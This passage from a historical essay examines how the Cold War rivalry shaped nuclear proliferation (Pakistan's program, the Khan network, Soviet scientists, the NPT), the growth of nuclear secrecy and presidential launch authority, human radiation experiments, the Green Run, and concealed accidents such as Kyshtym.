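Miller and Fuhrmann reach different results partly because they count different things. Miller leaves out research reactors, so the reactor behind India's bomb does not count as part of an energy program. Fuhrmann includes agreements that never led to a power reactor, and a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign such agreements. Kroenig also tested the effect of foreign help with building any research or power reactor and found that recipients were, if anything, less likely to get the bomb. Civilian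 sharing clearly helped India, but the evidence that it raised the risk of proliferation worldwide is weak.

### Pakistan and the war in Afghanistan

Pakistan began its weapons program in January 1972, weeks after losing a war with India. The Cold War affected how other countries responded to the program, though it was not the reason for it. In April 1979 the Carter administration cut off aid because of Pakistan's enrichment plant. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States then needed Pakistan as a route for sending weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 the Reagan administration offered Pakistan a six-year, $3.2 billion aid package, and Congress made an exception to the law that had stopped aid in 1979.

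A 1985 law, the Pressler Amendment, allowed the aid to continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, did so every year through 1989. In October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, Bush declined to certify and the aid stopped. Kroenig dates Pakistan's first assembled weapon to 1990. The certifications may therefore have been literally true, but under the law Pakistan could do nearly everything short of assembling a bomb and still receive aid.

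The United States tolerated Pakistan's nuclear program but did not supply it. In *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement* (2015), Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller argue that American officials kept pressing for limits and settled for a program without tests or declarations. Pakistan did not test until 1998. Sanctions might not have stopped a government so afraid of India. But American aid ended before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, resumed during the war and ended again after it, and the war is by far the best explanation for that timing.

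Pakistan then became a supplier. From 1987 to 2002 Khan's network provided enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and a bomb design to Libya. In late 2003 investigators seized centrifuge parts on their way to Libya aboard the ship *BBC China*, and Pakistan then shut the trade down.

Kroenig argues that senior Pakistani officials backed Khan to make trouble for the United States when relations were bad. This explanation fits the 1990s better than 1987, when American aid was still flowing. Wellerstein doubts that a divided government had a single strategy, and notes that a sum too small to matter to a state can be very attractive to an individual. Michael likewise thinks money held the network together. Pakistani archives might settle the question, but historians do not have access to them.

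Khan's network had an indirect link to the Cold War. The design that Libya later surrendered came from China, which had built on Soviet help. Kroenig observes that much of the history of proliferation is a chain like this, in which recipients later become suppliers. But Khan's centrifuges came from Western Europe, outside that chain. The network also did not produce every bomb that followed. Libya gave up its program, and North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium from its own reactor.

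### Soviet weapons scientists after 1991

The Soviet collapse created a different danger, because the Soviet Union had trained a huge weapons workforce during decades of competition and the new Russian state could not afford it. Tikhonov (2001), in *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex*, surveyed specialists in five of Russia's nuclear cities and at three missile enterprises. In the nuclear cities, more than 62 percent of employees earned less than $50 a month, and 58 percent of the experts had to take second jobs. Fourteen percent wanted to work outside Russia. At the missile enterprises, 21 percent said they would work in another country's military complex.

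For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes, and 21 percent said they would consider working in countries such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, an account of a lecture Ball gave in 2004, adds that scientists with experience of weapons research were neither more nor less willing than the others. Russia's atomic energy ministry had refused access to its institutes, so the survey missed most of the people who knew how to build a nuclear weapon.

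Half of the scientists in the survey had received Western research grants. Of these, 12 percent were willing to work in one of the four countries, compared with 25 percent of those without grants. Ball concluded that the grant programs worked. The difference is encouraging, but the grants were not assigned at random, and scientists who won them may have had better prospects at home or warmer feelings toward the West. The State Department program that awarded grants also paid for the survey. The two percentages average 18.5 percent across the two halves of the sample, slightly less than the reported 21 percent, which suggests that the figures come from somewhat different groups or questions.

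Moving to North Korea is much harder than saying yes to such a question, because a scientist has to find a recruiter, get past the Russian security services and uproot a family. Few cases are known. In 1992 Russian authorities stopped a large group of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. The IAEA reported in 2011 that a foreign expert who had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons program had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. Other departures may have stayed secret, but historians know of no country that got a nuclear weapon because Soviet scientists moved there.

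American aid probably helped. In 1991 Congress passed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The Nunn-Lugar program paid for safer transport and storage, and helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus send all the warheads on their territory to Russia by the end of 1996. Over about two decades it deactivated more than 7,600 warheads. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia also set up a science center in Moscow that paid weapons scientists to do civilian research. The results of the warhead work are easier to verify than the center's effect on scientists' decisions to stay, because inspectors can count dismantled warheads. These efforts would have been impossible at the height of the rivalry because they required Russian officers to let Americans into their weapons sites.

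### Restraint by the two rivals

Despite their rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Their main achievement was the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear-armed members promised to pursue disarmament. France and China didn't join until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

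Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) describes the regime as part bargain and part cartel. Some countries would comply only under pressure, and a superpower could not easily apply that pressure if its rival was ready to protect or supply the target, so the two had to act together. This was feasible only because most countries joined willingly. The paper traces the superpowers' cooperation to the trouble that proliferation had caused inside each alliance. China's break with Moscow and France's independence from Washington had shown both superpowers what they could lose through proliferation.

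Francis Gavin, in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), treats preventing proliferation as a lasting goal in its own right, which the United States pursued against friends as well as enemies. On that view, American restraint did not depend on the Soviet Union.

Rivalry could still prevent the great powers from limiting nuclear exports. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that competition among suppliers let buyers demand low prices and loose conditions. Only the great powers could stop this by organizing suppliers into a cartel, but their intense rivalry kept them from doing so until India's nuclear test in 1974. The next year they began to create the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed to restrict exports, especially of enrichment and plutonium plants. Gheorghe counts seven new nuclear states from 1945 to 1974, but only two from 1975 to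 1990.

The contrast is smaller than it looks. Two of the seven new nuclear states in the first period were the United States and the Soviet Union. Without them, the rate was one new nuclear state every six years in the first period and one every eight in the second. Seven of the 12 recipients on Kroenig's list also first received sensitive nuclear help after 1975, though he counts components while Gheorghe counts whole plants. The dates do not fit perfectly either. The rivals negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty during what Gheorghe considers a period of intense rivalry, and the suppliers' group survived the renewed hostility of the early 1980s.

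Alliances also reduced the demand for nuclear weapons. Kroenig's estimates imply that a defense pact with a nuclear-armed state lowered the risk of acquiring the bomb by more than 80 percent, while a long-running rivalry made that risk about eleven times as high. Both estimates are uncertain because they are statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on the United States for protection, gave up weapons programs under American pressure. France built its own bomb despite being a NATO member, and its president, Charles de Gaulle, asked whether the United States would risk New York to save Paris.

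In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By the end of 1979 about eight did. Kennedy was describing what might happen without new controls, so the gap does not measure how well the controls worked. According to William Spaniel, more than five times as many countries could have built nuclear weapons as did, so lack of ability does not explain the gap. He credits deals that rewarded governments for not building them.

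The rivalry sped up the bomb programs of China and Pakistan and gave both superpowers a reason to supply reactors to other countries, but it also produced alliances that made a bomb less necessary for many states. Its net effect on the number of nuclear states could have been close to zero, or even negative. Its effect on the spread of technology is clearer, since research reactors, trained scientists and weapon designs reached countries that would otherwise have waited longer for them.

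Some of the restraint may not last. Petrovics (2026) argues in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* that cooperation among the strongest nuclear powers was the foundation of nonproliferation, and that competition among the United States, Russia and China is now eroding it. Some of the talk about new nuclear bombs concerns American allies, the subject of Dalton's (2026) *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*.

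## Secrecy and the growth of nuclear security establishments

A government that wants to keep bomb designs from other countries must also keep them from most of its own citizens and legislators. The United States began doing this during the Second World War. As the Manhattan Project neared success, General Groves counted seven members of Congress who officially knew about the bomb, and Harry Truman learned of it only when he became president in April 1945. Congress made the secrecy permanent after the war, and officials came to use it to hide things that had little to do with foreign enemies.

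### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the bomb program from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a body of five civilians appointed by the president. It also created a legal category, Restricted Data, that covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" and all data on producing fissionable material or using it to generate power. Anyone who passed on such data to harm the United States or help another country could face life imprisonment or death.

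Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, points out two unusual features of the law. Restricted Data is "born classified", meaning secret from the moment it exists, whereas an ordinary document becomes secret when an official decides it should. Officials can only decide whether to release Restricted Data. The government also does not have to own the information, so in principle a physicist with no government job could create Restricted Data at home and break the law by publishing it.

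In 1979, the US government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and no access to Restricted Data, according to *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* in Physics Today. The government eventually dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether information can be "born secret", or classified from the moment it is created.

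Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, in December 1945, was narrower than the final law. It restricted only technical information, not basic science. Legislators found the two hard to separate, and early in 1946 they learned of Soviet spying in Canada and the United States. Scientists warned them that much of the physics was already public and that Soviet scientists would soon work out the rest. The government had published a history of the Manhattan Project, the Smyth Report, days after Hiroshima, and Soviet scientists read it in translation.

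The historian Alex Wellerstein argues in *Restricted Data* (2021) that Congress misunderstood what a country needs to build a bomb. The 1946 Atomic Energy Act guarded knowledge, although uranium and the plants to process it were much harder to obtain. According to *Loose Talk*, Shapin's (2021) review of the book, Wellerstein considers nuclear secrecy at best "security theatre". He thinks export controls and diplomacy did more to slow the spread of weapons. His verdict seems right for the Act's broad definition of restricted data but too harsh for some of the details it protected. For example, Pakistan saved years of work by using stolen centrifuge designs.

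### The size of the complex

For *Atomic Audit* (1998), Stephen Schwartz and his colleagues added up what the United States had spent on nuclear weapons. Brookings' *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996* gives a total of $5,481 billion in 1996 dollars, or about $96 billion a year. Future dismantling and cleanup would add about $340 billion. *Nuclear Reckoning*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts the program at roughly 29 percent of all American military spending in those years. The true cost is probably higher because, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, data are missing for some programs.

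Most of this money paid for aircraft, missiles, submarines and defenses rather than bombs. In the book's breakdown, nuclear secrecy cost $3.1 billion and congressional oversight of the program $0.9 billion, together less than 0.1 percent of the total.

The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. Wellerstein guesses that perhaps 1 percent of its workers knew before Hiroshima that they were building an atomic weapon. The wider system of secrecy kept growing, and by the mid-1980s roughly four million Americans held security clearances. Most of them worked for the armed forces or their contractors on matters other than nuclear weapons, so the nuclear workforce was far smaller.

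### Sole presidential authority

Truman played a smaller part in the bombing of Hiroshima than he later suggested. Groves wrote the order, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, approved it. Groves described Truman's role as "one of noninterference". On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb would soon be ready. Marshall replied that nobody was to use it on Japan "without express authority from the President". That day, Truman told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

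President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* traces sole presidential authority to this order. Under sole authority, the president can decide to use nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement. Truman enforced it by leaving the bombs with the AEC, so the armed forces could not use them on their own. In July 1948, when Defense Secretary James Forrestal raised the question of military custody, Truman said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to use a bomb. That September, the National Security Council put the president's authority in writing. Truman gave the armed forces only nine complete weapons during his presidency, starting in 1951.

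The White House said in November 1950 that "by law" only the president could authorize the use of the bomb, but no such law existed. The president's sole authority rested on directives, and lawyers later justified it by his constitutional role as commander in chief.

The concentration of power in one person therefore began as a restraint on the military. But civilian control did not require a single decision-maker. Truman could have shared the decision to use nuclear weapons with his cabinet or leaders in Congress. He also would promise Britain only information about their possible use, although a 1943 agreement had required British consent.

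The Soviet arsenal provided a new justification for the president's sole authority to order nuclear use. Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025) observes that Truman wanted to prevent nuclear use, while later defenders of sole authority wanted to make it fast. A president with a few minutes to respond to incoming missiles has no time to consult Congress. But the same authority covers a first strike, when there might be plenty of time to consult.

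### Eisenhower's advance delegation

Fear of surprise attack also led President Eisenhower to delegate some of his authority over nuclear weapons. A Soviet strike might kill him or cut his communications, leaving nobody able to order a response. In April 1956 he authorized air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and detailed instructions for senior commanders in 1959.

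According to Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, the commanders who received this power included the heads of SAC and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. They could use it after a major attack, nuclear or conventional, if they could not reach the president or had no time to do so. If Warsaw Pact armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war without further approval.

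Eisenhower knew this delegation was dangerous. He edited the draft instructions to prevent commanders from acting on an accident or bad information, and said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He also wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles worried that if the policy leaked, allied governments might restrict the weapons or expel American forces. Keeping the policy from Moscow had less obvious value, since Soviet leaders who knew of it would have had less reason to think that killing the president would prevent retaliation.

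By the time Eisenhower left office in January 1961, the armed forces held about 90 percent of the stockpile. Sealed-pit weapons had made it impractical for the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the nuclear material separately. That month McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, warned that a commander facing a large Russian attack could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not reach the president. Kennedy left in force the instructions that allowed this.

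Knight-Boyle recounts that until 1968, some standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even if China had taken no part in it. In October 1968, all the advisers at a meeting with President Lyndon Johnson recommended changing the orders. He agreed and also told commanders to answer a conventional attack only with conventional forces. The last known formal delegation, which allowed NORAD's commander to use small nuclear weapons for air defense, ended in 1992.

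The public had no say in any of these decisions. In 1983, Rosenberg's history of nuclear planning mentioned the advance instructions authorizing commanders to use nuclear weapons, but the first documents proving that the instructions existed appeared in the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). No commander ever used this power, and critics inside the system eventually persuaded a president to limit it. But that took more than a decade, and allied governments whose territory might have become the battlefield could not take part in the debate.

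### The radiation experiments

In 1994 President Bill Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, a group of 14 private citizens, to investigate experiments in which government-funded researchers had exposed people to radiation. Its 1995 *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* counts nearly 4,000 experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive material to trace processes in the body and probably did no physical harm. But some studies of children raised their lifetime risk of thyroid cancer by more than doctors would accept today. In several other experiments, patients died soon after receiving large doses.

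The best-known experiments began in 1945, when Manhattan Project doctors injected hospital patients with plutonium to learn how much of it the body retained. The patients could not benefit, but the results helped set safety limits for plutonium workers. In December 1946 a medical official recommended releasing a report on two of the patients. An AEC officer opposed the release in February 1947 because it would expose the experimenters and the government to "a devastating lawsuit", according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report*. A fuller study was completed in 1950, and plutonium safety procedures relied on it, but the public could not see it until 1971.

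In 1947 the AEC set rules that required patients' consent and some hope that the treatment would help them. The plutonium injections had met neither condition, so the AEC kept them secret. It also did little to circulate the rules, even among its own researchers. Mark Goodman, who studied secret radiation releases from the period, adds that the commission's insurance branch, whose job was to protect the AEC and its officials from legal claims, gained a formal role in declassification.

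Secrecy kept some victims of these experiments and their families from seeking redress, and it kept outsiders from objecting while the practices were still going on. But it probably did not cause most of the experiments. The committee found that doctors in the 1940s and 1950s commonly used patients in research without telling them, including in work unrelated to weapons.

The largest death toll the committee reported was among uranium miners, at least several hundred of whom died of lung cancer after breathing radon underground. The government was studying these men and knew the radon levels were hazardous, but it did not require the mines to install ventilation or adequately warn the workers. The arms race contributed to these deaths because the weapons program created the demand for uranium, though the failure to regulate the mines was a different fault from classifying documents.

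### The Green Run

On December 3, 1949, the Hanford plutonium plant deliberately released a large cloud of radioactive gas over eastern Washington state. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb three months earlier, and the Air Force wanted to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants and estimate their output from the gases they emitted. Earlier tests at Hanford had failed because the plant's pollution controls kept emissions so low that instruments could not detect the gases more than two miles away.

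Plant workers usually let used reactor fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before dissolving it to extract the plutonium. This gave radioactive iodine-131 time to decay. Its half-life is eight days, so a quarter remains after 16 days but only about one part in 2,400 after 90. For the Green Run, named after the uncooled or "green" fuel, workers waited 16 days and turned off the scrubbers, which normally removed about 90 percent of the iodine.

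The committee estimates that about 8,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131 escaped, almost certainly more than on any other day in Hanford's history. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a study by Congress's auditors, gives almost 28,000 curies, but that figure includes other radioactive material. The weather was bad for the experiment, and the cloud hung over the area for several days. Radioactivity on plants reached 400 times the level officials considered safe for livestock over the long term.

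Between 1944 and 1947, ordinary production at Hanford had released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine, more than 80 times as much as the Green Run. The AEC had since cut daily emissions by a factor of 1,000, and the Green Run broke the rules that made this reduction possible. Hanford's manager called the risk negligible but said his safety staff would resist repeating it. He did not know that children could take in the iodine by drinking milk from cows that grazed nearby. The committee later judged the Green Run's health risk negligible compared with that from Hanford's other releases.

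The intelligence benefit also seems to have been small. Classified Air Force histories do not mention the experiment, and a 1952 AEC report on detecting plutonium plants relied on Hanford's routine surveys instead. The government had a plausible reason to hide the purpose of the test, because the Soviet Union could have taken countermeasures, but less reason to hide the contamination from people living downwind. They learned of the release only after February 1986, when activists' requests led the Energy Department to publish 19,000 pages of records.

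Hanford staff had also deceived the plant's neighbors before the Cold War was fully under way. In 1946 a biologist from the plant, accompanied by two security agents, visited farms posing as an Agriculture Department expert on animal health. While the agents distracted the farmers, he held a radiation detector to the animals' throats to measure iodine in the thyroid. He recalled that the reasons for the deception included national defense and concern about how the public would react to news of a regional iodine problem.

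### The Soviet closed cities

The Soviet Union housed its nuclear workers in closed cities, which did not appear on public maps. Fences and guards surrounded the cities, and visitors needed permission to enter. In return, residents got better housing, food and schools than most Soviet citizens. By the end of the Soviet period, about 700,000 people lived in the ten main closed cities. Each city had a code name that combined the name of a larger city with a number. Workers in Arzamas-16, now Sarov, designed weapons, and those in Chelyabinsk-40, now Ozersk, made plutonium. The Soviet government concealed a 1957 explosion at the Chelyabinsk-40 plant for three decades.

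The United States also had fenced towns, but it opened Oak Ridge to the public in 1949 and Los Alamos in 1957, while the Russian towns of Sarov and Ozersk are still closed.

Soviet military spending was secret too. In May 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a defense budget of 77.3 billion rubles, nearly four times the official figure. Western estimates usually put military spending in the 1980s at 15 percent of the economy or more. Nobody knows the exact share, because Soviet prices were a poor guide to real costs and the arms industries got scarce materials and skilled workers first.

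Civilian officials often knew very little about their country's weapons. *Cold Dawn* (1973), John Newhouse's history of the arms talks that led to the 1972 treaty, describes how General Nikolai Ogarkov took an American delegate aside and asked that the Americans not discuss Soviet weapons in front of the civilians on his own delegation. The Communist Party's leadership, rather than the armed forces, ruled the country and kept political control over nuclear weapons. The secrecy helped the leadership avoid questions from everyone else.

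### Democracy and the garrison state

Critics of the American security establishment took their best-known phrase, "military-industrial complex," from Eisenhower's farewell address of January 17, 1961. In it, he warned against the "unwarranted influence" of a large permanent military combined with a large arms industry. He also feared that public policy could become captive to a scientific and technological elite. He still considered a strong military necessary, and his administration had built thousands of nuclear weapons and secretly delegated the power to use them.

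The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1953 that secrecy inevitably produces rule by an elite, because few people can influence a policy if few know about it. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he wrote that Americans had in effect handed decisions about nuclear war to guardians, the expert rulers of Plato's *Republic*. Dahl objected that choosing how many deaths to risk for a political aim is a moral judgment, and that physicists and generals have no special skill in making it. He thought declassifying documents would not be enough, since the subject is also too complicated for most voters to follow. He suggested that citizens chosen by lot could study the issues with expert help and advise the government.

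The historian Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the Manhattan Project became the model for the modern presidency. It had shown that a president could run a vast program with secret funding and almost no oversight, and later presidents used similar methods for covert operations and surveillance. Elaine Scarry argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear missiles are incompatible with democracy. The American constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and a conventional war needs large numbers of soldiers, who can refuse to fight, but a president can launch nuclear missiles with the help of very few people.

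Both books probably attribute too much to the bomb. Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 without a declaration of war, and didn't need nuclear weapons to do it. Abraham Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt had also greatly expanded presidential power in wartime. Scarry's point about how few people need to consent is harder to answer. Presidents have been cautious so far. *A Sobering Duty*, Kos's study of how each president dealt with launch authority, finds that most were horrified by the war plans and tried to avoid using the weapons. But this restraint came from their own judgment, and they did not always take their advisers' advice.

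The political scientist Aaron Friedberg makes the opposing case in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000). The title refers to a 1941 article by Harold Lasswell, who feared that constant danger of war would produce states ruled by "specialists on violence". Friedberg argues that this did not happen in the United States because Americans distrusted central government and their institutions gave opponents many chances to block its growth. Congress rejected Truman's plan for universal military training. Taxpayers and business groups resisted higher taxes and government control of industry, and private companies made most of the weapons. Military spending fell from about 14 percent of the economy in 1953 to less than 5 percent in the late 1970s, while the rivalry continued. Friedberg thinks these limits helped the United States outlast the Soviet Union, which had few of them.

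Friedberg's evidence is strong on taxes, conscription and industry, where Congress had to vote and people could see what the government was taking from them. Dahl and Scarry write about information and the power to launch weapons, which presidents could control without asking much of the public. Friedberg's account may help explain why that power mattered so much. Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons partly because they were cheaper than a large army, so the resistance to taxes and conscription that prevented a garrison state also made the country more dependent on weapons that very few people controlled.

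### Secrecy before the Soviet rivalry

Much of the American secrecy began because of Germany. In February 1939 Leo Szilard started asking physicists to withhold research on nuclear fission, and by June 1940 a committee of American scientists was reviewing papers before publication. As Quist recounts, the government had declined to get involved. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists mismeasured graphite's properties, rejected it and spent the war short of the alternative, heavy water. They might have corrected the mistake if they had seen the American results.

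Civilian scientists also introduced compartmentalization, the rule that people may know only what their job requires. The government's civilian research committee adopted it in 1940 to convince the armed forces that professors could keep secrets. Groves later enforced it much more strictly. He already wanted to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, but compartmentalization would have existed without that aim.

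The Soviet state was secretive long before it had an American nuclear rival. In the 1930s Stalin's government ran prison laboratories and hid the output of its arms factories. It later extended these methods to nuclear weapons production in the closed cities. Israel and South Africa, which were outside the superpower rivalry, also hid their bomb programs, so some secrecy probably comes with any attempt to build nuclear weapons.

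The Soviet rivalry had more influence on what happened after 1945. News of Soviet spying helped persuade Congress to pass the broad version of the Atomic Energy Act, and fear of a Soviet surprise attack mainly explains Eisenhower's delegation. The Green Run would have had no purpose without a Soviet program to spy on. By contrast, Truman claimed sole authority before the Cold War to restrain his own generals, and the AEC hid the plutonium injections from American lawyers and newspapers. The rivalry contributed indirectly to hiding the injections by making secrecy normal, which gave officials an easy way to avoid embarrassment.

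Secrecy continued after the Cold War ended. Shapin reports that in 2015 American officials made 53,425 new decisions to classify information and marked 52.8 million documents as secret because they contained material already classified. Terrorism and new rivals explain part of this, as does the tendency of bureaucracies to continue their work.

### What oversight returned

Courts, Congress and activists recovered some control during the Cold War. In 1974 Congress allowed judges to examine whether documents needed to be secret, and the health department issued rules to protect research subjects. In 1984 a federal court ruled that hazardous waste law applied to the weapons plant at Oak Ridge, which had been regulating itself. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary began a much larger release of records in December 1993, and the Department of Energy published the Clinton administration's account of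 how it had changed the rules that kept documents secret for too long.

The recovery was incomplete. The advisory committee found in 1995 that the government could still conduct secret research on people, in some cases without their informed consent. It also found that something like the Green Run could happen again, because officials could use national security exceptions to avoid public review. When GAO described the Green Run report in 1993, the Air Force was still withholding several passages. Restricted Data remains a category in American law.

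Launch authority has changed least. Permissive action links and the end of advance delegation made it harder for a commander to act alone, but they left the president's power intact. Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the president need not consult anyone, even before a first strike, and that bills to limit this power have attracted few supporters in Congress. In a poll she cites, 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with the arrangement. The Pentagon reaffirmed the president's sole authority in 2024. In May 2026, during a war with Iran, Slovic and McDermott warned in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the president might use nuclear weapons unwisely, and they called on Congress and senior officials to prevent it.

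## How the three harms fed and offset one another

Accidents, the spread of nuclear technology and unaccountable power also affected one another directly. Secrecy made some accidents more likely by hiding earlier ones, and some protections against unauthorized use left fewer people in control. These links complicate the claim that rivalry was the common cause of all three harms, because harms that cause each other tend to occur together even without rivalry.

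### Missing accident reports

When Carl Carlson surveyed weapons safety for Sandia in the late 1950s, he wanted to start from past accidents. Stevens writes that Carlson found little data, no deep understanding of what had happened, and no channel for telling Sandia's engineers about new accidents. The people designing the safety switches therefore had trouble learning how switches behaved in a crash. The National Security Archive describes the armed services as "recalcitrant" about giving Carlson data. He recommended that the Pentagon report every accident and incident to the AEC. His work contributed to the creation of a joint center in 1958 to coordinate the response to accidents, and after 1959 the services reported about 130 a year.

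The services probably withheld information from Sandia's engineers to protect their own independence and reputations more than to keep secrets from the Soviet Union, since the engineers had security clearances and had designed much of the hardware. But secrecy did keep out the journalists, courts and legislators who might have forced the services to disclose more. Such outside pressure ended the long delay over the short-range missiles on alert bombers, after what the National Security Archive calls "evasive actions" by senior officials.

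Sometimes a reviewer from another agency was enough to get a weapon's flaw fixed, without any need to reveal the details to the public. A safety review of the Polaris A-3 submarine missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with metal shields around the launch circuits and fire the missile. The Navy proposed changes, but Richard Shay, an AEC official, thought they did not go far enough. Carl Walske at the Pentagon agreed, and the Navy had to make further changes costing millions of dollars.

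Some secrecy did make weapons safer. In January 1958 an Air Force safety group warned that anyone who knew a warhead's circuits could detonate it with a little time and equipment. The group proposed relying on physical security. Stevens's supervisor at Sandia, Bob Peurifoy, wanted a safer design as well, and had Stevens add switches that would close only in flight. By 1961 Stevens also worried that the manuals given to military crews would teach a saboteur too much, and he recommended making them less detailed and giving them to fewer people. An accident report, such as one about a bomb catching fire, would help a saboteur much less than a wiring diagram.

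### The explosion at Kyshtym

On September 29, 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the secret plutonium plant in Chelyabinsk-40 after its cooling system failed. The accident is named after the nearby town of Kyshtym because Chelyabinsk-40 did not appear on maps. Fallout settled over about 20,000 square kilometers, where 270,000 people lived. The Soviet government did not admit the explosion until June 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* reports that 10,000 people had to leave and gives a much smaller area of about 1,000 square kilometers, which probably covers only the more heavily contaminated land.

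The CIA had reports of a nuclear accident in the Urals from 1958 onward but did not publicize them. People in the West first heard of it in 1976 from Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biochemist living in England, who wrote that buried waste had overheated and erupted like a volcano, killing hundreds. In November 1977 the CIA released some of its reports, with passages deleted, to a citizens' group called the Critical Mass Energy Project. *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*, a newspaper story from the time, describes the group's complaint that the agency had kept what it knew secret for nearly 20 years.

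American officials responsible for nuclear waste did not believe Medvedev's explanation. When Representative Morris Udall asked the Energy Department what the accident implied for the handling of waste, Under Secretary Dale Myers replied in January 1978 that the department had been "unable to conceive of a credible accident" caused by exploding waste. He also assumed that the Soviets in the 1950s had stored waste much as the Americans did, with the most radioactive liquids in steel tanks. If he was right about the storage, the explosion was a warning about American tanks that the officials in charge of them had missed for twenty years.

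The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* contains Myers's letter and an account of an American team's visit to the Soviet Union to discuss nuclear safety. The Americans asked about the accident several times and showed their hosts a *New York Times* article on it. The hosts said they knew nothing about it and that their agencies dealt only with peaceful power plants. They may have been telling the truth, since few Soviet civilians knew what happened in the closed cities. Either way, an exchange meant to improve safety produced no information about one of the worst nuclear accidents up to that time.

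It is unclear how well the CIA understood the accident. Rabl (2012) writes in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* that informants and aerial photographs had given the agency a clear picture by 1960. But the CIA's October 1978 memorandum, *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident*, referred to a reactor accident and called a massive explosion of stored waste "a scientifically incredible event". The agency evidently knew that something serious had happened but was wrong about the cause. American scientists were also wrong about the cause. Their study, quoted in *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019), blamed a series of minor incidents, sloppy practices and rumor. Soviet files that became available after 1991 showed that Medvedev had been much closer to the truth.

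Rabl thinks the CIA kept quiet to protect the new nuclear industry and to avoid questions about Hanford. The 1978 memorandum partly supports this. An advisory panel had suggested publishing an account to correct exaggerated stories about the accident. The officials advised against it because nobody was pressing them to publish and the agency might get "caught in the middle" of the American debate over nuclear power and waste. They did not mention Hanford. Their reasons in 1978 may not explain the silence around 1960, when the agency also had informants to protect.

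If the CIA had published what it believed, it would have spread a mistaken explanation at first. But engineers outside the agency could have started arguing about it in the early 1960s, and some might have asked whether a waste tank could explode.

### Accidents that could look like attacks

Carlson warned in 1959 that an accident "might be mistaken for the opening round" of a nuclear war. This danger was more serious because Eisenhower had given some commanders advance authority to respond. An accidental explosion that also cut communications could have looked like the situation his instructions covered, and a commander would have had to work out, perhaps within minutes, whether it was an accident.

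If the more dangerous bomb at Goldsboro had exploded, officers would probably have recognized the cause, since the crew had already reported trouble and a single explosion in rural North Carolina would be an unlikely first strike. Sagan's hypothetical crash into the Thule radar station would have been harder to interpret. But neither the Goldsboro crash nor the real one near Thule set off a false alarm of an attack. An accident could plausibly have led to war, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that secrecy kept people from learning about accidents.

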